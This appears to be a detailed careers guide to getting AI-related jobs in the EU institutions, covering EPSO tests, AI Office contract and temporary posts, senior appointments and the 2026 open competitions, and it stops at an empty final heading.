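EPSO scheduled test sessions for 17 June, 22 July, 6 October and 19 November 2026. It expects to release results about a month after each session, or nearer six weeks after the November one. Candidates normally receive an invitation in their EPSO account at least two weeks before the test, and EPSO tells them to check the account every three days. EPSO does not automatically send a second invitation to candidates who miss their session.

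### Where candidates drop out

Some candidates drop out of recruiters' searches without noticing, because a CAST registration stays visible for only six months unless they update it or confirm their interest. Someone who registered for the AI Office's call in early September 2026 and then forgot about it would disappear from searches in early March 2027, when most of that year's openings could still be to come. To stay visible throughout 2027, they would have to log in and update or confirm at least twice.

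Far more candidates probably drop out because nobody contacts them. EPSO warns that departments will test, interview and hire only a limited number of the people in the database. For its single legal officer post in 2026, the AI Office said it would notify only those it selected for interview. Silence after the large call is harder to interpret because DG CONNECT repeats its search whenever a post falls vacant, so a candidate who heard nothing in January might still get an invitation in October.

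Candidates have some influence over that search, because departments shortlist on the basis of what people have written in their applications. EPSO encourages as much relevant detail as possible. The person doing the first search may not be a specialist, so a researcher who has red-teamed models for dangerous biological knowledge should say so in the terms the Commission uses, and not just list "machine learning" with a few publications.

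A candidate who fails the test must wait at least four months before any department can invite them to a test for the same function group or a higher one. Someone who failed on 19 November 2026 could not sit it again until 19 March 2027, and then only if a department shortlisted them again. Candidates who think a question was wrong have until the end of the day after the test to complain.

Passing the tests may not lead to an interview or a job at first. Departments can interview several people for each vacancy, and the Commission states that neither a test invitation nor an interview commits it to offering a job. EPSO writes in its rules that those who pass "will be invited" to an interview or further tests, but in its FAQ that they "may be invited". It is safer to plan as if an invitation is not guaranteed.

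A pass in the test lasts ten years, and any department can then invite the candidate straight to an interview for a post in the same function group or a lower one, whatever the profile. For example, a pass obtained for a finance post in another department also counts for a technology post in the AI Office. Candidates can't book the test themselves, so the only way to pass it before the AI Office contacts them is to interest another recruiter first. That may be worth trying, since a candidate who has already passed doesn't have to wait for the next test session.

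The Commission's call doesn't give the number of applicants, so candidates can't calculate their odds of getting one of the 40 openings. Experienced model evaluators with EU citizenship are scarce, so their chances are probably better than the size of the database suggests. Generalists compete with many more people whose CVs look like theirs.

### Earlier calls

The first calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants opened on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Candidates had just under three weeks to apply. Technology specialists needed a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant subject, plus at least one year of technical experience. The Commission treated work on model evaluations, alignment and red-teaming as an advantage. By 2026 those subjects had their own sub-profile,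 and a master's degree was no longer required.

In December 2024, the office opened calls for legal and policy officers, with a deadline of 15 January 2025. Both jobs required three years' experience, in EU digital legislation for legal officers and in EU digital policy for policy officers, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Recruits could end up in any of five units, including those that fund or promote AI. When these calls opened, the Commission was still recruiting technologists from the March call, which had closed nine months earlier.

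Transformer reported that the office planned to add another 35 people by the end of 2025, though not necessarily all as contract agents. Three calls followed in the summer of 2026. Besides the large one, unit A.2 advertised for a legal officer and an administrative assistant, both with a deadline of 17 August. Candidates for these two posts emailed a CV and an application form directly to the unit. According to the European Commission, the assistant could help run the AI Office's own recruitment, from screening applications to organising interviews.

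The legal officer post required the same experience as the legal profile in the large call, but its deadline was three weeks earlier. A lawyer who watched only for the large calls would have missed it. The December 2024 announcement mentioned a sign-up for updates from the AI Office, and EPSO's website lists current vacancies.

The AI Office also changed its requirements for lawyers. In 2024 it wanted people who could draft guidelines and decisions, but by 2026 it wanted people who had already taken part in audits or investigations.

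### A 2024 notice that still looks current

One notice from the first round still misleads people because it gives a deadline of 27 March without a year. It advertises the technology specialist jobs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the AI Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024) gives the full deadline as 27 March 2024. The notice itself puts the interviews between late spring and autumn 2024, and RegImpact's *The AI Office is hiring* (2024) dates the notice to 22 March 2024.

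Other sites have copied the notice and treated it as new. Foxxe Labs' *EU Extends AI Act Implementation Deadlines, Scales Enforcement Capacity* gives the deadline as 27 March 2026. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enters Active Enforcement Phase* (2026) describes a recruitment drive that had supposedly just ended. Feedbagel's *The AI Office is hiring* repeats the notice without a year, next to current news.

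A reader who trusts these copies could think they had just missed a call in spring 2026. Worse, someone with a bachelor's degree could rule themselves out because of a master's requirement that the office has since dropped. The pay figures in the old notice are also out of date.

The simplest check is to look for the vacancy on EPSO's website. The entry for the large 2026 call, the European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026), gives a complete deadline and a reference number that includes the year. Comparing that year with the deadline is useful because even official notices contain errors. For example, the European Commission (2026) advertised an AI governance post in its IT department, DG DIGIT, with a 2026 reference number and a May 2025 deadline.

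### What happens after six years

Recruits are not guaranteed the full six years. The initial contract lasts one year, and the first nine months are probation. Staying longer requires a renewal, which depends on the interest of the service. For people who start in 2027, the first renewals will mostly fall in 2028, under a long-term budget that was still being negotiated when the Commission published the call.

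According to EPSO, the only contract agents at the institutions' headquarters who can get contracts that may become open-ended are those in function group I, which covers manual and basic support work such as driving. They can therefore have more job security than contract agents who evaluate frontier models at the Commission.

Staff hired in the same round will reach the six-year limit at about the same time. A technologist who joined in autumn 2024 must leave contract status by autumn 2030, and the legal and policy officers who started in spring 2025 must do so by spring 2031. The office may be in the middle of long investigations by then, and the people who know those cases best may have to leave.

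The six-year limit may matter little to someone who intends to return to a laboratory or a university. Six years is a long time in AI research, and they may well leave sooner anyway. The limit is more serious for someone who moves a family to Brussels or wants a career in public service, because they will have to spend part of the contract preparing for the next selection.

Open competitions are the main route to a permanent post, but they are not timed to fit contract agents' terms. EPSO went seven years without holding the general competition for graduates before reopening it in 2026, according to Euronews (2026). An agent hired soon after the previous competition could have served the full six years without a chance to sit it. There were specialist competitions in between, but only people with the relevant background could enter them.

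Internal competitions offer a second chance, but someone who joins in January 2027 could not enter one until January 2030. The institution decides when to hold them, and the 5% cap on successful contract agents means many good candidates will fail. Anyone who wants to stay should therefore enter every open competition they qualify for from their first year.

A contract agent can also apply for a temporary agent post. These posts are paid on the same higher scale as officials and often carry more responsibility, but they are usually time-limited too.

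The fourth option is to move to an EU agency, where a contract can become open-ended. A CAST pass is valid for ten years, so someone who passes in November 2026 and works in the AI Office from early 2027 to early 2033 would still have almost four years to use the result. The drawback is that no agency has the AI Office's powers over model developers. The Commission's representations in the member states and the EU's delegations abroad also offer contracts that can become open-ended, but they have little need for people who test models.

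It is less clear whether the limit restarts when an agent moves to another institution. The Commission's notices refer to a maximum of "6 years in any EU Institution". This seems to mean six years in each institution, so an agent could start again at the Parliament or the Council, but it could also mean six years in total. Anyone planning a second contract would be safer getting written confirmation from the new employer.

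### Similar posts in other EU bodies

Other parts of the EU administration hire contract agents for AI work at the same level, mostly to manage or protect the institutions' own systems. The DG DIGIT post in Luxembourg is one example. In early 2025, the European Commission advertised in *IT Project Officer* (2025) for an AI expert to join the incident-response team at CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, advertised for an AI validation specialist in Luxembourg with a deadline of 27 July 2026, according to Untalent's *AI Validation Specialist* (2026).

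These jobs give an outsider EU experience and, in most cases, a CAST pass that the AI Office can use. But the CERT-EU and DG DIGIT posts were the same type of Commission contract as AI Office posts, so a specialist who spent two years in either would probably have only four years left to work in the AI Office. For someone who mainly wants to evaluate frontier models, such a post makes sense only if they want the job itself or would stay briefly.

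Many such openings never appear in an AI Office call, so candidates have to look in several places. The European Documentation Center Differdange lists separate vacancy pages for the Joint Research Centre, the EU agencies and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service.

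## Temporary agent posts and senior scientific roles

People with several years' experience can aim for a temporary agent post instead of a contract agent post. Temporary agents hold posts in the establishment plan, the list of jobs that an institution's budget authorises, and unlike contract agents, they can lead a team. But these posts are scarce, and officials and people who have passed a competition have priority for ordinary vacancies.

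### When the Commission hires a temporary agent

The Commission normally fills permanent posts with officials. According to its vacancy notices, it uses temporary agents to fill vacant positions for a set time or to do highly specialised work. Contract agents provide extra capacity in fields with too few officials and do not occupy a post in the establishment plan. A department with a free post but no suitable official can therefore look for a temporary agent, while one with money but no free post has to use contract agents. This is probably one reason the AI Office's large calls have been for contract staff.

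Article 2 of the CEOS sorts temporary agents by the kind of post they hold, and the vacancy notice cites the point or points that apply.

| Point of Article 2 | Kind of post | Limit under the CEOS |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A post that the budget classes as temporary | One fixed-term renewal; any further renewal is open-ended |
| (b) | A permanent post, filled temporarily | Four years, plus one renewal of up to two |
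| (c) | A job with a commissioner or a political group | None |
| (d) | A permanent post paid from the research budget, filled temporarily | Four years, plus one renewal of up to two |
| (f) | A post in an EU agency | One fixed-term renewal; any further renewal is open-ended |

Points (b) and (d) matter most for ordinary posts in the AI Office, where the European Commission offers less time than the law allows. In a 2025 notice for an AI Office post, it offered a first contract of one to three years and a single extension of up to two years, for a maximum of five years, one less than a contract agent can stay.

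Temporary agents have a better chance than contract agents of moving into a permanent job. Article 29 of the Staff Regulations opens internal competitions to them by default, and the 5% cap on successful contract agents doesn't apply to them. Each competition still has its own conditions, such as a minimum length of service.

### A team leader post in the AI Office

The 2025 notice shows how the rules work for a mid-career candidate. DG CONNECT was looking for a team leader for "Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products" in the AI Office's unit A.2, which handles regulation and compliance. The deadline was noon on 2 June 2025.

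The job concerned high-risk AI systems, particularly AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The team leader would supervise lawyers, policy officers and technical experts, oversee the drafting of legislative proposals and guidance, chair sub-groups of the AI Board, and deal with the organisations that write technical standards. The job had little to do with frontier models, and its description included almost nothing that a researcher who evaluates language models does.

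The experience requirements were long and specific. The Commission wanted a master's degree in law and at least five years of legal work after qualifying, four of them leading or coordinating a team. It also required at least five years' experience in each of four areas:

- EU legislation and policy, including substantial experience of drafting legislative proposals or implementing legislation
- legal or policy analysis of complex technical issues, backed by publications or official documents
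- representing an organisation at high-level events
- interpreting, drafting or applying the product safety laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act

One person could gain all four at once, but few jobs outside a public administration would provide them. Drafting experience is especially hard for outsiders to get, because the Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. The notice also listed previous work in or with the EU institutions as an advantage. Outsiders can qualify, but the requirements best fit someone who already works in the Commission or a national ministry, or who has advised one for years.

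Candidates applied directly to the unit, as they did for its legal officer post in 2026, and a panel chose a limited number for interview.

Before outsiders saw the notice, the Commission had published the vacancy internally and to the other EU institutions, and had notified laureates (people who have passed a competition). Candidates from these groups had priority under Article 29, and the Commission could recruit a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit for the post. An outsider therefore had to offer something these candidates lacked.

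The grade was also less attractive than it looked. The cover page gave a range of AD 5 to AD 12, but the annex set much lower limits for anyone hired as a temporary agent:

1. The starting point is the grade of a new or planned competition in the same field.
2. If there is no such competition, the grade is AD 5.
3. The Commission may grant AD 6 or AD 7, depending on its needs, the responsibility of the job, the labour market and the length of the candidate's relevant experience.
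4. It may grant AD 8 in very exceptional circumstances, and nothing higher.

The higher grades in the advertised range were therefore open only to people who were not joining as temporary agents, in practice mainly serving officials. A lawyer with 12 years' experience who joined as a temporary agent could have led this team at AD 6, while an official in the same job could have been at AD 12. Candidates should read the annex of such a notice before the cover page, and ask about their grade before they resign from another job.

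### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The Commission can offer outsiders a much higher grade when it advertises a senior post separately, as it did for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission, rather than the AI Act, created this post to guide the evaluation of general-purpose models. When the Commission presented the office on 29 May 2024, it said the head would work under the guidance of a scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. By mid-June it had filled every leadership post except this one and the head of the AI Safety unit, as Agence Europe reported in *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

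The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among the EU's own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, thought this was a mistake. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written more than 100 days after the AI Office was set up, they argued that the institutions were very unlikely to already employ a highly qualified AI scientist. They also expected the choice to affect later recruitment, since the adviser would influence whom the office hired and good scientists would be reluctant to join without a strong scientist in charge.

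Their evidence came from the British and American AI safety institutes. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience in frontier laboratories. The American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety about as quickly. However, neither institute had to recruit under the Staff Regulations, a difficulty that Petropoulos and Reddel recognised. They suggested that if the Commission's rules really prevented it from recruiting from outside, the AI Office might have to confine itself to regulation and leave the promotion of trustworthy AI to a new institution.

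On 25 October 2024, Bertuzzi reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* (2024) that the Commission had found nobody suitable for the post inside the institutions and would accept external candidates. He added that internal politics had initially delayed the recruitment.

The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advertised a temporary agent post at grade AD 13, five grades above the highest grade in the team leader notice and one below the chief economist post that Fiona Scott Morton gave up in 2023. The adviser would lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the AI Office, with a particular focus on testing and evaluating models. The vacancy was open from 15 November to noon on 13 December 2024. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) estimated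 the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month.

In May 2025, five months after the deadline, Euronews reported that the Commission had received dozens of applications for the post but had not appointed anyone. Transformer reported that it was still vacant that autumn, and Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reported the same in December.

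Applicants waited more than a year, and the reason for the delay is not public. Pay may have put off some researchers at AI companies, but the Commission still received dozens of applications. Perhaps none of the applicants was good enough, the Commission's preferred candidate declined the post, or the procedure stalled.

The adviser is now Alessandro Abate, professor of verification and control at Oxford. He works on methods for checking that systems with random behaviour, including autonomous ones, do what they should. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* is undated, but it places the appointment when the EU was beginning to enforce key parts of the AI Act, which suggests summer 2026.

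Abate's appointment to the scientific panel of independent experts points to the same period. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* lists him as one of three Italians on the panel, whose 60 members the Commission announced on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. He could hardly have served as an independent expert while working for the AI Office, so he probably became adviser after that date. If so, the AI Office had no lead scientific adviser for its first two years, and he was appointed to the post at least 17 months after applications closed.

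Abate is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had called for, although he comes from a university, while the hires they admired in London and Washington came from frontier laboratories. He works in Britain but meets the citizenship rule because he is Italian.

### The head of the AI Safety unit

The AI Safety unit, A.3, had no permanent head for about 18 months. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, ran it in the meantime. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), citing the French news outlet Contexte, reported on 13 June that the post would go to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, but he was never appointed.

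The job went to Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving Commission official. Bertuzzi reported the appointment on 19 December 2025, and Politico dates it to January 2026. Delescluse had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the allocation of EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no specific experience in AI safety, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article relaying Politico's report.

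The choice makes more sense if the job is mainly to run a unit within the Commission. A head of unit has to get recruits approved, obtain the agreement of other departments and make sure that decisions against companies follow the right procedure. An official with two decades in digital policy knows how to do this, while a scientist from a laboratory would have to learn it during the first investigations. The argument against the appointment, which Petropoulos and Reddel made about the adviser, is that specialists want to work for someone who knows their field. With Abate as adviser, the office now has both a senior scientist and an experienced administrator, but it had neither for most of its first two years.

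Some specialists joined the unit below that level. According to Transformer, its first member of staff was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος notes that Simon Möller, formerly at Google in Zurich, describes himself on LinkedIn as a workstream lead for AI safety. Technical people can therefore direct part of the work without becoming head of unit.

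### The odds for experienced candidates

The AI Office has nine leadership posts: the director, six heads of unit and two advisers. These posts rarely become vacant. After the first appointments in June 2024, only two of the original posts were still open, and one of those went to an insider. An outsider who wants to lead the office's scientific work may have to wait years for a suitable vacancy, and the job may require a professor's record or a long career in administration.

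Team leader and other administrator posts come up more often, but the 2025 notice suggests that they can be just as specialised. Neither general experience in AI policy nor exceptional technical ability would have been enough for that post. Mid-career specialists should look for a notice that matches work they have already done for several years, and should keep their current job while they wait. The Junior Professionals Programme is not an alternative for them, as it is a separate Commission scheme for people early in their careers.

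Experienced candidates can improve their chances by passing an open competition. Those who pass, called laureates, hear of vacancies before the general public and have priority over anyone the Commission could hire only as a temporary agent.

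## Open competitions for permanent posts

Outsiders who want a permanent post in the EU institutions normally have to pass an open competition, which earns them a place on a reserve list but not a job. In 2026 EPSO opened a general competition for graduates and several for specialists, including one in AI. The graduate competition accepted any degree, required no experience and drew 117 applicants for each place. The AI competition required at least five years of relevant work, so most people early in an AI safety career could not enter it.

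### How the 2026 competitions work

Older competitions ended with an assessment centre, where candidates gave a presentation, took part in a mock meeting and had an interview. The Brussels Times' *The golden gateway* describes an official who passed in 2011 and was the only one of 12 candidates to succeed on his day. EPSO has since dropped that stage. Candidates now take every test online under remote supervision, and nobody interviews them until a department is thinking of hiring them.

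1. The candidate fills in a CV and an application form on EPSO's website, chooses two test languages and uploads an identity document. Nobody can change an application after the deadline.
2. By a later deadline, the candidate uploads diplomas and any proof of work experience the competition requires.
3. The candidate takes verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests, which have the same format and pass marks as the CAST test for contract agents.
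4. Graduates then take tests of EU knowledge and digital skills, while specialists take one test in their field.
5. Everyone still in the competition writes a 40-minute essay, based on documents about EU matters that EPSO publishes beforehand.
6. EPSO ranks the candidates on their multiple-choice results. The selection board marks the essays and checks the eligibility of only the highest-ranked, in principle no more than 1.5 times as many people as there are places.
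7. The board puts the best of these on the reserve list.
8. A department with a vacancy interviews people from the list and decides whom to hire.

EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) for graduates uses most of the test scores to rank candidates. EPSO's notice for AI and cybersecurity specialists and the notice for the AD 7 competition in IT each use only one score.

| Test | Questions and time | Pass mark | Share of final score, graduates | Role in ranking, IT specialists |
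|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 20 in 35 minutes | 10 out of 20 | 35% | None |
| Numerical and abstract reasoning | 10 in 20 minutes, then 10 in 10 minutes | 10 out of 20 combined | None | None |
| EU knowledge | 30 in 40 minutes | 15 out of 30 | 25% | No such test |
| Digital skills | 40 in 30 minutes | 20 out of 40 | 25% | No such test |
| Field test | 30 in 40 minutes | 15 out of 30 | No such test | Decides the ranking alone |
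| Essay | 40 minutes | 5 out of 10 | 15% | None |

Candidates are eliminated if they miss any pass mark, skip a test or leave one unfinished. The pass marks are only half the available points, and in a popular competition most candidates who pass every test will still be rejected because others ranked higher.

EPSO ranks graduate candidates provisionally before anyone marks the essays. Verbal reasoning counts for 40% of this ranking, and the EU knowledge and digital skills tests count for 30% each. If EPSO converts each result to a percentage before weighting it, a correct verbal reasoning answer adds 2 points out of 100, compared with 1 point for EU knowledge and 0.75 for digital skills. Verbal reasoning therefore deserves the most practice per question. Candidates only need to pass numerical and abstract reasoning comfortably, since those tests don't count towards the ranking.

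Specialists are ranked entirely by their score on 30 questions about their field. There are only 16 possible passing scores, from 15 to 30, so many candidates will tie. Everyone tied for the last available place goes through, so the list can be longer than planned, but one wrong answer could still keep a candidate off it.

The late eligibility check is another risk. Candidates declare when they apply that they meet the conditions, and the board checks this against their documents only if they rank high enough. Someone can therefore do very well in the tests and still be rejected because a job didn't count as relevant or a certificate was missing. Graduates had to upload their documents by 7 October 2026, before taking any tests. The deadline for the AI and cybersecurity competition is 14 January 2027.

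EPSO expects candidates for remote tests to install the software and complete the system checks in advance. If something goes wrong during an AI or cybersecurity test, they must report it at once and then write to EPSO within three calendar days, with evidence that they tried to solve the problem. EPSO rejects later complaints.

### The odds in the graduate competition

The graduate competition leads to posts at AD 5. Applicants needed a degree of at least three years, awarded by 30 September 2026, so final-year students could apply before they graduated.

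Before the 2026 round, EPSO had last held this competition in 2019, when 22,644 people took part. Shortly before applications closed in March 2026, Euronews (2026) reported a forecast of 50,000 to 60,000 applicants and a success rate of about 3%. EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives the final count as 174,727, almost three times the upper forecast and nearly eight times the 2019 figure.

| Number of applicants | Chance of one of the 1,490 places |
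|---|---|
| 22,644 (as many as in 2019) | 6.6% |
| 50,000 (lower forecast) | 3.0% |
| 60,000 (upper forecast) | 2.5% |
| 174,727 (actual number) | 0.85% |

The first row hypothetically applies the 2019 turnout to the number of places in 2026. It is not the success rate of the 2019 round, which had its own number of places.

The chance of getting a job is even lower if the institutions do not recruit everyone on the list. If they recruited only half, about 0.43% of applicants, or roughly one in 235, would get a permanent post.

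These are averages, and a well-prepared candidate should do better. Applying required little more than an online form and a scanned identity card, so many of the 174,727 applicants have probably not prepared, and some will not turn up. The competition is still very hard to pass, because the board will mark only about 2,235 essays and nearly 99% of applicants will be out before that stage. About two in three of those whose essays are marked should reach the list.

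Many competitors already know the institutions well. EPSO found that 90% of applicants did not work for the EU, which leaves about 17,500 who did, almost 12 for every place. They include people on temporary contracts who want to stay. They have no formal advantage in the tests, but they may find the EU knowledge questions easier, and a department may prefer to hire someone it has already worked with.

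No part of the competition gives credit for expertise in AI safety. The digital skills test covers everyday abilities such as finding information, creating content and staying safe online. A machine-learning researcher should do well, but so should many other graduates. Such a candidate will benefit more from preparing for the other tests than from reading about the AI Act.

Some governments help their citizens prepare for the competitions. Sweden has offered free training for almost seven years and the Netherlands provides free courses and materials, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Bătălia pentru viitorii birocrați ai UE*. Poland and Ireland have run intensive sessions on the reasoning tests. This help has not necessarily produced more applicants. The Dutch made up 2% of candidates in 2019 and 1.6% in 2026, although they are 3.9% of the EU's population. Dutch and Swedish candidates may still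 want to look for these courses before paying a private company.

### Why EPSO split the tests in two

EPSO originally planned for graduates to take all their tests before it marked any of them. On 30 June 2026 it changed the procedure, citing "an unprecedented number of candidates" (EPSO, *Notice amending the notice of open competition*, 2026). All candidates now take the reasoning tests first, and only those who pass take the EU knowledge test, the digital skills test and the essay.

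The change means EPSO no longer has to run three further tests for people who have already failed. Candidates also learn their reasoning results before they have to prepare for the rest. The amendment doesn't change the weights, so the verbal score still counts in the ranking. If the weighting works as described above, someone who just passes with 10 out of 20 will have lost 20 of the 100 preliminary points before the second part, which is probably too much to make up against so many competitors.

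EPSO expected the reasoning tests to start in October or November and planned to spread candidates over several days. The tests were due to run from 9 to 13 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026). The article appeared on the first morning, so it confirms the timetable but not that the sessions went smoothly. If every applicant took part, EPSO would have to test about 35,000 people a day. EU Training, a company that prepares candidates for these tests, had expected EPSO to wait until its system could handle the volume. Its *What's coming up in July 2026* (2026) named technical readiness as the main uncertainty in the timetable.

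Applicants cannot rely on a particular start date. The 2019 round took 26 months from announcement to reserve list. The Brussels Times reported that the 2026 round should be quicker, but that was before EPSO knew how many people would apply. At the 2019 pace, the list would come out around April 2028, and graduates who want to work on AI policy in the meantime would need another job.

### The specialist competitions

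Four fields, spread over three competitions planned or opened in 2026, are of particular interest to AI specialists.

| Field | Grade | Places | Application period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | AD 7 | 184 | Closed on 10 June 2026 |
| Artificial intelligence | AD 8 | 240 | 8 September to 13 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | AD 8 | 254 | 8 September to 13 October 2026 |
| AI law | AD 7 | Not yet announced | Planned for 9 December 2026 to 20 January 2027 |

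AI and cybersecurity are two fields of the same competition, and candidates could enter only one. Data science belongs to an earlier competition that also covered IT infrastructure, IT project management, and clouds and networks, so someone with the right background could have applied for data science in spring and for AI in autumn.

EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* gives the deadlines but not the number of applicants, so the odds for AI and cybersecurity are uncertain. They are probably better than for graduates, because the experience requirement rules out most people who applied at AD 5. In the AI field, the chance of a place would be 4.8% with 5,000 applicants and would fall to 0.85% only with about 28,000.

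Specialist applicants also all take every test before getting any results. EPSO published the AI and cybersecurity notice after it had split the graduate tests, but the notice kept the original arrangement. After the tests, the board will look at the essays and documents of about 360 AI candidates and 381 cybersecurity candidates.

People who protect model weights or study AI-assisted attacks could consider the cybersecurity field. Its duties include penetration testing, red-teaming, incident response and trying out AI tools for security work. Graduates in machine learning or data science can qualify if their studies also focused on security, which they can prove with a thesis, a semester's worth of courses or a peer-reviewed paper published during their studies. Most of the duties concern general IT security, so the AI field would better suit someone who wants to investigate model developers.

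The data science competition required nearly the same experience as the AI one, although it led to a post one grade lower. EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) for the AD 7 fields required five to seven years' experience for people with a relevant degree. The relevant degrees for data science included mathematics, statistics and AI, but not computer science itself. Computer science graduates had to show a specialisation, coursework or a thesis in data science, or have eight years' experience.

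### Who qualifies for the AI competition

The AI field has four combinations of education and experience, and a candidate needs to meet only one.

| Education | Relevant experience after that degree |
|---|---|
| Three-year degree in a listed subject | 7 years |
| Four-year degree in a listed subject | 6 years |
| Five-year degree in a listed subject, or a master's or doctorate in one | 5 years |
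| Three-year degree in any other subject | 9 years |

The listed subjects include AI, computer science, data science, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics and mathematics. Another subject can count if the studies focused on AI, which a candidate can show with a formal specialisation, a semester's worth of AI courses or a thesis on AI.

Experience counts as relevant if it matches the duties in the notice. It must be paid, and the candidate must have worked within an organisation or provided services to clients. A job that is only partly relevant can count for less than its full length:

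- If more than 75% of the tasks are relevant, the whole period counts.
- If 50% to 75% are relevant, three quarters of it counts.
- If 25% to 50% are relevant, half of it counts.
- Below 25%, none of it counts.

A researcher might, for example, have finished a master's in machine learning in 2019, gained a doctorate on testing language models in October 2023 and evaluated models for a public institute ever since. The master's meets the education requirement. A completed doctorate counts for up to three years of experience, whether or not it was funded, and the job adds three more, which makes six years in total, one more than required. The work is also relevant, because the notice lists designing benchmarks to assess models' capabilities and risks as an example of a relevant duty.

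A colleague with the same education who received the doctorate in October 2025 would have only four years of relevant experience and could not enter the competition. After a typical doctorate in the subject, a researcher needs about two more years of relevant work to qualify.

As worded, the notice counts only experience gained after the qualifying degree. Suppose a physicist first studies AI in a doctorate. If the doctorate is their qualifying degree, the years spent on it don't count as experience, and they need five years of work afterwards. Many people in AI safety have switched from physics, neuroscience or philosophy, and they should check which of their degrees qualifies before counting their years of experience.

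Two document requirements could cause trouble for candidates from this field. British diplomas awarded since 1 January 2021 need a statement of equivalence from an authority in a member state, while older ones do not. People who have lived on research grants must prove that they worked for an employer or client. EPSO accepts contracts and payslips from employees, and invoices or order forms from the self-employed. An independent researcher whose only document is a grant letter may struggle to satisfy the selection board.

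The rules are much harder to meet for a governance researcher with a bachelor's and a master's in politics. If neither degree focused on AI, they need nine years of relevant experience, which means having worked on AI since October 2017, when few AI governance jobs existed. If AI made up 60% of their work at a think tank, only three quarters of their time there counts, so they need twelve years instead of nine.

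A master's thesis on AI could cut the requirement to five years. The notice is unclear on whether a politics thesis about AI regulation counts, so the board would have to decide. A politics graduate who later takes a master's in AI or data science is more likely to qualify, because under the notice a master's in a listed subject counts whatever the person studied before. But the five years start only after that degree.

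Even then, the experience has to fit the duties, which include policy work but, according to the notice, all require technical expertise. Someone who has assessed companies' safety frameworks or tracked the development of general-purpose models could make a good case that their experience qualifies, but years of organising conferences about AI would probably not count.

For most governance researchers without a technical or law degree, the graduate competition is therefore the realistic option, despite the low odds of success. It may not return soon, as EPSO's *Upcoming opportunities* (2026) lists none for 2027. The list does include a competition in security, defence and international affairs for April 2027, which may suit people who work on the international side of AI governance. EPSO has yet to confirm its date, fields and grade.

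### The AI law competition

The AI law field of the AD 7 competition for lawyers is the best match for a lawyer who wants to enforce the AI Act as a permanent official. The other three fields are criminal law, procurement law and litigation.

EPSO's calendar of 8 September 2026 gives 9 December 2026 as the publication date and 20 January 2027 as the deadline, but marks both as to be confirmed. EPSO had earlier expected to publish the competition in 2027, according to EU Training's *EPSO Competitions 2026*. Lawyers should check EPSO's website for the notice rather than rely on either date.

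The number of places and the experience required won't be certain until the notice is published. The Staff Regulations require at most a year's experience for AD 7, but EPSO can ask for more, as it did in the IT competition at the same grade. A lawyer with three years' experience might qualify for a contract post in the AI Office but not for this competition.

If the timetable holds, applicants will have six weeks over Christmas and the New Year. They can start collecting employers' certificates earlier, since EPSO wants these to describe duties in detail. They can also practise the reasoning tests, which have been the same in all the 2026 competitions described here.

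EPSO plans another competition in February 2027 for lawyers in four fields, probably competition, financial, monetary union and energy law, which EU Training listed as a separate group. Competition lawyers are useful to the AI Office because they know how to investigate large companies. The Office's call for contract staff accepted their experience.

### Building AI as well as regulating it

The AI competition serves all the institutions, and most of them do not regulate AI companies. They do use AI, for example to search documents or help staff with their work, and they need people to choose, build and maintain these systems. The notice therefore groups the duties into three categories:

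- Technical specialists design, build, test and run AI systems. They choose models, prepare data, lead development teams and advise on whether to build a tool or buy it.
- Governance and compliance specialists make sure that AI systems meet the AI Act, data protection law and internal policies. They oversee testing and put safeguards into contracts.
- Policy specialists advise on new AI laws and their enforcement. They follow the market for general-purpose models, watch for new risks and check that decisions are technically sound.

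Under the notice, successful candidates may have to do any or all of these tasks, depending on what the department needs. Someone who enters the competition to regulate frontier models may therefore hear first from a department that wants an internal chatbot. EPSO's publicity suggests that such jobs will be common, since it presents the competition as one for IT professionals and features a member of staff from the Commission's IT department.

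This breadth also affects how to prepare. EPSO says only that the field test is specific to the chosen field, so the list of duties is the best guide to its content. Besides evaluation and the AI Act, the list includes cloud services, data pipelines, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. An expert on dangerous capabilities who has never deployed a product could score lower than an ordinary software engineer.

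The single ranking is a weakness for the AI Office because it covers people with very different skills. A good score shows broad knowledge of AI, but not the ability to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers. The office has to assess that ability in the interview, and it can interview only candidates who did well enough in the broad test to reach the list.

### From the reserve list to a job

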